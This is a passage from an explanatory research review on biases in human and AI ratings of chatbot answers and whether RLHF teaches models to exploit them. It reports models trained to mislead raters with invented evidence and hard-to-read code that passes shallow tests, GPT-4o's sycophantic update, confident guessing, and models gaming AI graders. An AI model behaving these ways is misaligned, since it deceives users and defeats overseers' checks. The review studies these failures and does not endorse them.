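The clearest differences are in values. In the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from valuing security to valuing self-expression. On the first scale, for example, someone grieving might prefer a reply that draws on their faith or one that avoids religion.

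In each of the five countries, the average preference was near the middle of both scales, but each combination of values had a substantial number of supporters. National averages therefore hide most of the disagreement, and a Brazilian and an Italian may agree more with each other than with their neighbours.

AI models showed much less variety. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, and almost all of the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Those answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Even among four answers to the same request, usually none expressed traditional values.

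This can hide disagreement in preference data. If four answers to a grieving person are all secular, a religious rater and a secular one may choose the same answer, and the dataset records agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn preferences along these two scales from PRISM's original answers. They solved this in Community Alignment by asking a model to write four answers that represented different values. Some of the agreement in PRISM could therefore come from the similarity of the models' answers rather than from preferences the raters share. This explains the agreement about length less well, because the answers did differ in length, and it cannot explain the same result in Community Alignment, where the answers differed in values by design.

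People also differ in what they ask for in their own words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Even people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus or reliable sources, others wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted unpopular opinions they thought AI was suppressing.

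On tone, participants disagreed most about whether an AI should seem human. Of the 15% who brought this up, 57% wanted it and 33% opposed it. Some requests also differed between groups in an analysis that adjusted for other characteristics. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for warmth and helpfulness. People with postgraduate degrees were 11 points less likely to ask for politeness and 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. People from Germany and culturally similar countries were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty.

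The last result matches the weaker trust in confident wording that Rathi and colleagues found among German speakers. It is tentative, though, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe their comparisons as exploratory and had no hypotheses in advance. The two people who sorted the answers into categories also agreed only moderately. And participants wrote just a few sentences each, so someone who did not mention honesty may have taken it for granted.

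People who ask for different things may still reward the same things. Chen and colleagues found no link between participants' relative priorities and the weight they gave to length. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations for accuracy. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate how someone can want the truth and still pick a less truthful answer, and raters with very different values could all do the same.

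Participants who said it was important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less than others did, which is the one sign that values and polish are connected. Chen and colleagues did not expect this and offer no tested explanation. If the finding holds up, a panel chosen for its varied values might also vary somewhat in how much it favors length.

### Gaps in the evidence

None of these studies repeats Hosking and colleagues' assertive-wording experiment in a language other than English, and Rathi and colleagues measured reliance but did not ask participants to find mistakes. A proper test would have native speakers write confident and doubtful versions of the same claims in several languages, and count how many errors local raters miss in each. Literal translations would not be enough, because a Japanese phrase for "I think" may express less doubt than the English one. Including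 raters who speak no English would also help, because they have had less exposure to its conventions.

The experiments on overconfident advisers and witnesses also leave this question open, because they did not compare countries. People in a culture that values modesty might punish overconfidence sooner, or they might only expect others to show confidence more quietly.

Raters from different countries may also be more alike than the populations they come from. PRISM, its follow-up and the bilingual experiment all recruited through Prolific, as did Hosking and colleagues. People on Prolific choose to do online tasks for pay, and many learn to work quickly. A student in Mexico and a retired teacher in Poland who both do this may judge answers more similarly than their neighbours would. Experience with chatbots could be making raters even more similar. Among the participants who returned for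 the PRISM follow-up, daily use of AI had risen from 5% to 32% in two years, and only 2% had never used it. If people learn what a good answer looks like partly from the same few chatbots, some of their agreement may be recent.

Researchers have also studied people outside these sites, but to answer other questions. YouGov's participants chose between values, the content moderators judged headlines, and the clinicians from at least 28 countries rated medical answers that differed in both length and content. None of these studies changed only the length or only the confidence of an answer and compared the effect between countries.

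## Do experts, careful raters and AI judges escape these biases?

Experts also favour long and well-formatted answers, though usually less than lay raters do, and AI judges favour them at least as much as either group. Extra time and payment for accuracy can help raters who could find an error if they tried harder, but do little for raters when the subject is beyond them. People and AI systems make partly different mistakes about facts, which is the best reason to combine them, but both favoured polished answers in the one direct comparison.

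### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

MultiPref allows that comparison because two experts, two lay raters and an AI judge (OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo) assessed each of its 10,000 pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues split the human choices into two expert samples and two lay samples. The table shows the strength of each preference, with negative values where raters avoided the trait.

| Trait | Experts (two samples) | Lay raters (two samples) | GPT-4-Turbo |
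|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All five groups leaned the same way on every trait. By a rough conversion, experts chose the longer answer about 66% of the time and lay raters about 70%. The two expert samples never differed from each other by more than 0.02, and neither did the two lay samples, so the small gap between experts and lay raters on length is probably real. Replacing every lay rater with an expert would remove about a sixth of the preference for length and hardly any of the preference for bold and italic text.

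Findeis and colleagues suggest that lay raters and the AI may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts do. It may also be that experts value length just as much but notice more differences in quality. When an expert sees that the longer answer is wrong, length no longer decides the vote, so the preference for length looks weaker even though each extra line counts as much as it does for other raters. If so, experts would be as easy to mislead as anyone else on questions outside their knowledge.

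### Specialists in their own field

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians resist the influence of style, although specialists should be the hardest to impress with it in their own field. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians tended to choose longer answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the best average rating for harmlessness but came second to last in their preferences, though the models had not all answered the same questions.

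Length mattered less on a website where clinicians compare answers from different models. According to *MedArena* (2026), winning answers had a median of 4,386 characters and losing ones 3,804. But length no longer predicted the votes once the analysis adjusted for other style features, while bold text and lists still did. Clinicians may have been responding to formatting, which long answers tend to have more of. The analysis adjusted only for style, not quality, so the preference for lists may have been partly justified.

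Votes on scientific answers are the clearest exception. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. The number of citations only weakly affected their votes, with a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena, a similar platform for AI search tools. Voters cared more about whether the citations were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed the SciArena data and found no preference for longer answers either. When an answer's length relative to its rival grew by one standard deviation, its probability of winning fell by 1.2 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

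Expertise may not be the only reason for this. SciArena converts the models' answers to a standard format with citations before anyone votes, which removes some of the polish that voters could have rewarded.

### Time to look things up

Experts are scarce and expensive, so it would help if ordinary raters could catch errors by doing research. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments from the organisation Modulo Research. The larger one gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without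 using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. That comes to about 16 hours of research per person.

After reading GPT-4's answers and searching, participants were right on 73% to 74% of the questions. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without checking it. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after the search, even when the answer was wrong.

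Some of that rise could be reasonable. Suppose a person gives the AI a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, confidence should rise to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%.

If the search finds a contradiction, confidence should drop to zero. Since 60% of wrong answers would survive the search at 83% confidence and the rest would drop to zero, average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 50%. In the experiment, that average rose. Unless participants had trusted the AI too little at first, they must have given too much weight to evidence that agreed with it. The search still had some value, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

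The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* includes participants' explanations, which suggest how this happened. Many treated the lack of a contradiction as support. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and decided that the AI must be correct. Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4, but they did no better than the others. Experts later judged that, when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of these questions were likely to point a non-specialist towards the error.

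The experiment measured how much people trusted an AI they knew was usually right, not whether they preferred polished answers. Recchia and colleagues note that expert judges might show less of this bias. But 20 minutes per question is far more time than raters usually get.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several unnamed models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also blurred separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The study is largely qualitative, and the researchers changed the scoring forms along with the tasks, so denser tasks may not be the only cause.

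### Paying people to be right

Raters might check more carefully if mistakes cost them money. Two large experimental projects seem to disagree about this.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The Next Web covered this research in its article on AI advice that made people less accurate but more confident. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI adviser nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing by declining. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

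| Experiment | AI advice, no money at stake | AI advice, money at stake | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 3 | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 4 | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

People with AI advice were more accurate when money was at stake in all three experiments, but they still reached only half to two thirds of the accuracy of people without AI. In Studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to ask the AI, and they asked less often when money was at stake (in Study 3, 4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't). In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically and accuracy still doubled with money at stake, so people must have overruled the advice more often.

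People still seldom admitted ignorance. In Study 4, with both advice and money at stake, they declined only 7% of the questions and were wrong on about 79%. At 10 cents per answer, they lost about 39 cents on average over six questions, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no such benefit from payment. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that participants were told an AI had extracted, and they decided whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Half of the participants could win a 75 pence bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference to their accuracy.

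The size and form of the payments may explain part of the conflict. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, turning a wrong answer into a right one was worth 20 cents, and participants in Studies 3 and 4 saw a reminder of this with every question. In the emissions task, someone with an average chance of the bonus could expect 7.5 pence for the whole job. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

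The tasks also rewarded different behaviour. When advice is nearly always wrong, people become more accurate just by trusting it less. In the emissions task, three of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were correct, so participants who rejected more figures would have lost points as well as gained them. They needed to read the tables better, and some errors were hard to see even with effort. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules.

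Recchia and colleagues offered much more money, also without a clear benefit. The second wave of their freelancers could earn $15 for every right answer, on top of their normal pay. Among those who did not receive the AI's research questions, accuracy was 74% in both waves. The waves also had different instructions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the bonus. In the smaller experiment, 192 people questioned an AI model before answering, and telling half of them about a £6 bonus had no significant effect. But that bonus depended on whether an AI could improve by imitating their questions, not on whether their answers were right.

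These results are consistent if money changes how willing people are to rely on AI but not what they can check. Paying for accuracy also requires an answer key, which developers rarely have for preference data.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus in the emissions task. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. This held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They recommend measuring attitudes to AI in advance, where possible, and recruiting people with different views. The benefit for preference data is less certain, because someone who distrusts AI has the same reason to distrust both answers in a pair. Scepticism would change their vote only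 if it led them to check more.

### Why AI judges may inherit human preferences

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. It does not get tired or rush to earn more, but it may have learned its standards from people who did. A reward model learns its standards directly from raters' choices, so it picks up any undeserved credit they give to length. A chatbot acting as a judge may inherit this preference less directly. If human ratings trained it to write long, structured answers, it may also favour such answers when judging.

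GPT-4-Turbo's results on MultiPref are consistent with this, since its preferences were at least as strong as those of the human groups on every trait in the table. The results do not show where those preferences came from, and the model dates from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides newer evidence from AI judges of medical answers. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places, after adjustment for the model that wrote it and its position on the page. In a second test, which used multi-turn conversations, the gain reached three places. Longer answers may deserve some of this gain.

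### Many AI judges, few independent votes

AI judges on a panel often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base design, and also if both were accurate. The result for accurate models matters because developers would want to use those models as judges.

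A standard formula converts such overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole panel counts as one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

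Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons between AI systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because the equivalent number of independent judges, n, cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation (1/ρ). That limit is about 2.6 in the first study and 4.8 in the second.

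Using a different type of AI judge does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that both tended to make errors in the same places. Possible causes are shared training, overly literal reading, conventions missing from the scoring instructions, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference scores. The data could not separate these causes.

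### Do people and AI judges make different mistakes?

An AI's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another AI's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The tasks included checking facts, spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception by models. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, while the correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60.

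On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5% the reverse was true. Both were wrong on 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 13% (people's error rate of 37.5% multiplied by Sonnet's 34.7%). People and AI therefore share many mistakes, but a person still adds more new information to an AI's judgement than a second AI does.

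That information is hard to use, because someone has to know when to believe the person and when to believe the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets and confidence measures, and even the best selection rule for each did slightly worse on average than relying on the better of the two. People's judgements were also less independent when they had help from AI. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, though Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause and effect.

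*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in detecting AI-generated images in legal evidence. The correlation in correctness was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one AI model, and 0.66 to 0.84 among four AI models.

Neither study shows whether people and AI judges are swayed by the same features of style, because both measured whether judgements were right without varying the length or tone of an answer. Their correlations also reflect difficulty as well as shared biases, since everyone can get an obscure question wrong without being biased. People and AI could make different factual mistakes and still both overrate longer answers. MultiPref's human raters and its AI judge all tended to prefer longer answers, so a mixed panel might catch more errors than either group alone but still favour the longer answer when it missed them.

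## Does training on human ratings make models exploit these biases?

Training on human ratings can make models exploit these biases, especially when the reward depends little on whether an answer is true. In the main experiment on this question, RLHF made people accept many more wrong answers, while the models became hardly any more accurate. Critics later found that in one of the two tasks the model lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary training. Two well-known cases from 2025 suggest similar effects outside the laboratory. But current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer, so training does not have to produce confident errors.

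Here, a model "exploits" a bias when training has made it produce answers that score well because of the bias. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for their score, so a model can come to mislead people without intending to.

### How a small bias grows

During RLHF, some of a chatbot's candidate answers are more accurate or more polished than others, and the reward model gives higher scores for both qualities. Polish may raise the score only slightly, but it does so on nearly every question, so the effect builds up over successive rounds of training.

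Models can also learn polish more easily than accuracy. A chatbot that has learned to add headings and a closing summary can do so on any subject, but learning the boiling point of bromine does not help it get the dates of the Thirty Years' War right.

We can extend the score equation to see how much of the improvement goes to each. Raters who cannot check an answer notice only some of its merits and faults, and a reward model trained on their choices inherits this weakness. Leaving out noise and personal differences, the reward for answer a is then

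r(a) = k · q(a) + w · p(a),

where k is the fraction of real differences in quality that the reward reflects. If quality and polish vary independently among the candidates and follow normal distributions, the idealised training described earlier, with strength β, raises their averages by

- gain in quality = β · k · V(q)
- gain in polish = β · w · V(p)

where V is the variance, a measure of how much the candidates differ.

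Suppose w is 0.5, V(q) is 0.25 and V(p) is 1, so the candidates differ more in polish than in quality. If the reward reflects quality fully (k = 1), half of the rise in reward comes from better answers and half from polish. If it reflects only a fifth of the differences in quality (k = 0.2), polish accounts for 96% of the rise, even though the raters' liking for polish is the same.

Quality can fall if the more polished candidates tend to be less accurate. When k is 0.2, quality falls if its correlation with polish is below −0.2. When k is 1, quality does not fall at any correlation in this example. Real answers do not follow such neat distributions, and the penalty for moving too far from the starting point limits β, but the example shows that the harm from a bias depends heavily on how well raters can judge the truth.

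Whether a model learns to exploit these biases also depends on what it can do. If a chatbot lacks the information to answer a question, its answers are right only by luck. Rewarding the correct ones teaches it nothing about the next question, but it can still learn to make its answers more persuasive.

### Testing trained models on people

Researchers had already seen models exploit reward models. In one case, a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write long, lower-quality answers. Such failures do less harm if readers can tell that the answers are worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

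They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small model from Meta, Llama 2 7B, answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, another small model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

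For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated a rater instead. Raters in a pilot study had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. These rewards agreed with real raters' judgements almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

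The people who judged the models' work were better qualified than typical raters. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Wen and colleagues had dropped other candidates for carelessness, cheating or agreeing with everything. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement on a reading question, $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a correct, fully confident verdict on a program. For each task, they judged the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

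| Result | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The false positive rate rose by about 24 points on reading questions and 18 on programs. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model got wrong cannot explain the rise. After the model's task-specific training, raters were wrong about which of two answers was correct 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

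The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and for programs from the trained model they spent slightly longer and ran more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes about the trained model's work, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The reward models for the reading task were trained on other people's judgements, so whatever persuaded those people seems to have persuaded the new raters too. We would expect this if raters largely share the weakness.

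The reading model learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to support them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that raters wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

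### Did the model have enough information to be right?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they were trying to build on this experiment when they noticed that their copies of the reading model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers. They found that the original code cut each passage after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as not containing enough information to answer the question.

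The reward model was not given any of the passage, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but had almost no way to detect whether it was true. In the equation above, k was close to zero, and the model could usually be right only by luck. These conditions are close to the worst for learning the truth, but they leave plenty of room for learning to persuade.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the whole passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%.

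The missing text was only part of the reason for the difference. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have helped. In those instructions, they asked the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and explained which quotations a checker had matched to the passage. Ordinary raters seldom get that much help, so the corrected experiment may be too favourable to RLHF.

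They did not repeat the study with human raters either, so we do not know whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Even if they had, people might still have been better off. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Wrong answers that people accepted would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%, because there would be fewer wrong answers.

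Wen and colleagues replied, in an earlier version of the critique, that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents the training as standard practice.

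The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model to see in full, and a limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect. This part of the experiment also used only ten raters, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward came from two simple tests, not from human ratings, so the result shows how a model exploits shallow checking but provides little evidence about length or tone.

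The measurements of human raters still stand. Skilled people working under tight time limits, with money at stake, accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. A model trained on a reward that hardly reflects the truth can therefore learn to persuade people. The experiment does not establish that RLHF normally has this effect, because a developer would normally let the model see the text it was asked about. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only how far it does so in practice.

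Similar conditions can still arise in real training. Raters often judge answers they cannot verify, and chatbots get questions they cannot answer. The experiment is a better guide to those questions than to the average question.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, the version on Chatbot Arena was a different, experimental one. Findeis and colleagues compared the two by giving the public version the prompts that the arena version had answered. The next table shows their results beside the preferences of arena voters in mid-2024. Both columns use their measure of strength, which runs from −1 to 1.

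| Trait | Preference of arena voters | Arena version compared with public version |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.03 |

On all four traits, the arena version differed from the public one in the direction that voters favoured. Its strength for verbosity was 0.97, which means that it wrote the more verbose answer in at least 97% of pairs. Voters chose the more verbose answer only 58% of the time when two answers differed in verbosity. The arena version was also more enthusiastic (0.95) and used more bold and italic text (0.96).

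This is what strong optimisation for a moderate preference would look like. If longer answers win even slightly more often, a developer that wants to win votes has reason to make every answer longer, until the length starts to annoy people.

However, the comparison covers only the models' answers, so it cannot show how Meta trained the arena version. Meta could have produced much of the same style with written instructions. The comparison also does not show whether the longer answers contained more mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found that an earlier Meta model, Llama 2, was unusually assertive, but this finding does not show the cause either.

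### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has been more open about a failure of its own. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This sycophancy is different from polish, but it can arise through the same mechanism, since people tend to reward agreement as they reward length.

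OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on several rewards at once. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can press under an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

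Adding a reward can reverse a model's behaviour if the reward has enough weight. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer, and user feedback adds 2. If user feedback makes up a quarter of the total weight, the flattering answer loses 0.25 points (0.75 × −1 + 0.25 × 2). If it makes up 40%, the same answer gains 0.2. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though neither the users nor the main reward had changed. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

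OpenAI's checks before release partly relied on the same kind of judgement. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Asking users what they like can't easily reveal that a model has become too eager to please. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about developers who look through a few answers themselves, since a convincing wrong answer can mislead them too.

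OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much that data mattered. But the company had access to the training records and little to gain from blaming its own reward, so its account is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of the two Maverick versions.

### How often current models guess

Leading models make confident errors at different rates, which suggests that training on human ratings does not inevitably produce them. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many topics that lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is how often a model guesses wrong instead of declining, as a share of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The October 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the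 new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

A low rate alone does not make a model good. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking. The rate also does not measure how much a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra gives more correct answers than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it has fewer occasions to guess than a less knowledgeable model.

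For example, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 18% of all questions. A model that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest is wrong on about 6%. The first model is more useful if the user can check its answers, but otherwise the second is safer.

The strongest models do not have to guess often, either. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late September on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability, partly because it made fewer such errors. A month later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on that index and on AA-Omniscience, which gives credit for knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers. But newer models do not always guess less. Carbon guesses more often than Argon did, according to Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking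 the world's no. 1 spot* (2026).

Scores have risen since the test began. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. A model scores zero when it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, the best score was 44, but Artificial Analysis has revised the test, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

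These results do not show why the models differ, because developers disclose too little about their training. They also measure whether a model answers, not whether it states its guesses confidently or marks them as doubtful. Still, the wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to control guessing, and that they can train a capable model without accepting a high rate of it.

### Human ratings and checkable rewards

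Developers now also train models on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training relies on these checkable rewards and how much on human ratings. In its 2025 account, OpenAI listed rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, following its published rules for model behaviour and giving answers that users like, but did not say how much each counted. The balance can also change from one update to the next, as it did with GPT-4o.

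Wen and colleagues trained their models again, this time rewarding the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose in both tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. Raters also became better at judging how far to trust the programs. In the reading task, though, raters often said they were unsure, because the reward no longer encouraged the model to explain its answers well.

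A checkable reward can encourage errors too if it treats a wrong answer no worse than an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. If its chance of being right is P, guessing earns P − c(1 − P) points on average. This is positive when

P > c / (1 + c).

With no penalty for a wrong answer (c = 0), a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, it should guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, only when it is more than 75% likely. Some of the guessing in current models could therefore come from rewards that involved no human raters. The reward for passing two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task had a related weakness. It could be checked perfectly, but the tests were too shallow to separate good programs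 from bad ones.

AI judges can also replace human raters on tasks that have no simple check, but models may learn to produce whatever those judges score highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives a personal impression, not a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

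Checkable rewards are most useful where the right answer is already known, so much of the remaining training still depends on human ratings, or on AI judges that may share human preferences. This includes training on medical and personal advice, explanations of unfamiliar subjects and summaries of long documents. Raters often can't verify these responses, k is low, and even a modest liking for polish can have a large effect. Developers can change the reward to give less credit for style, but they first have to know how much of that credit is undeserved.

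## Can a large and diverse panel cancel a bias that its members share?

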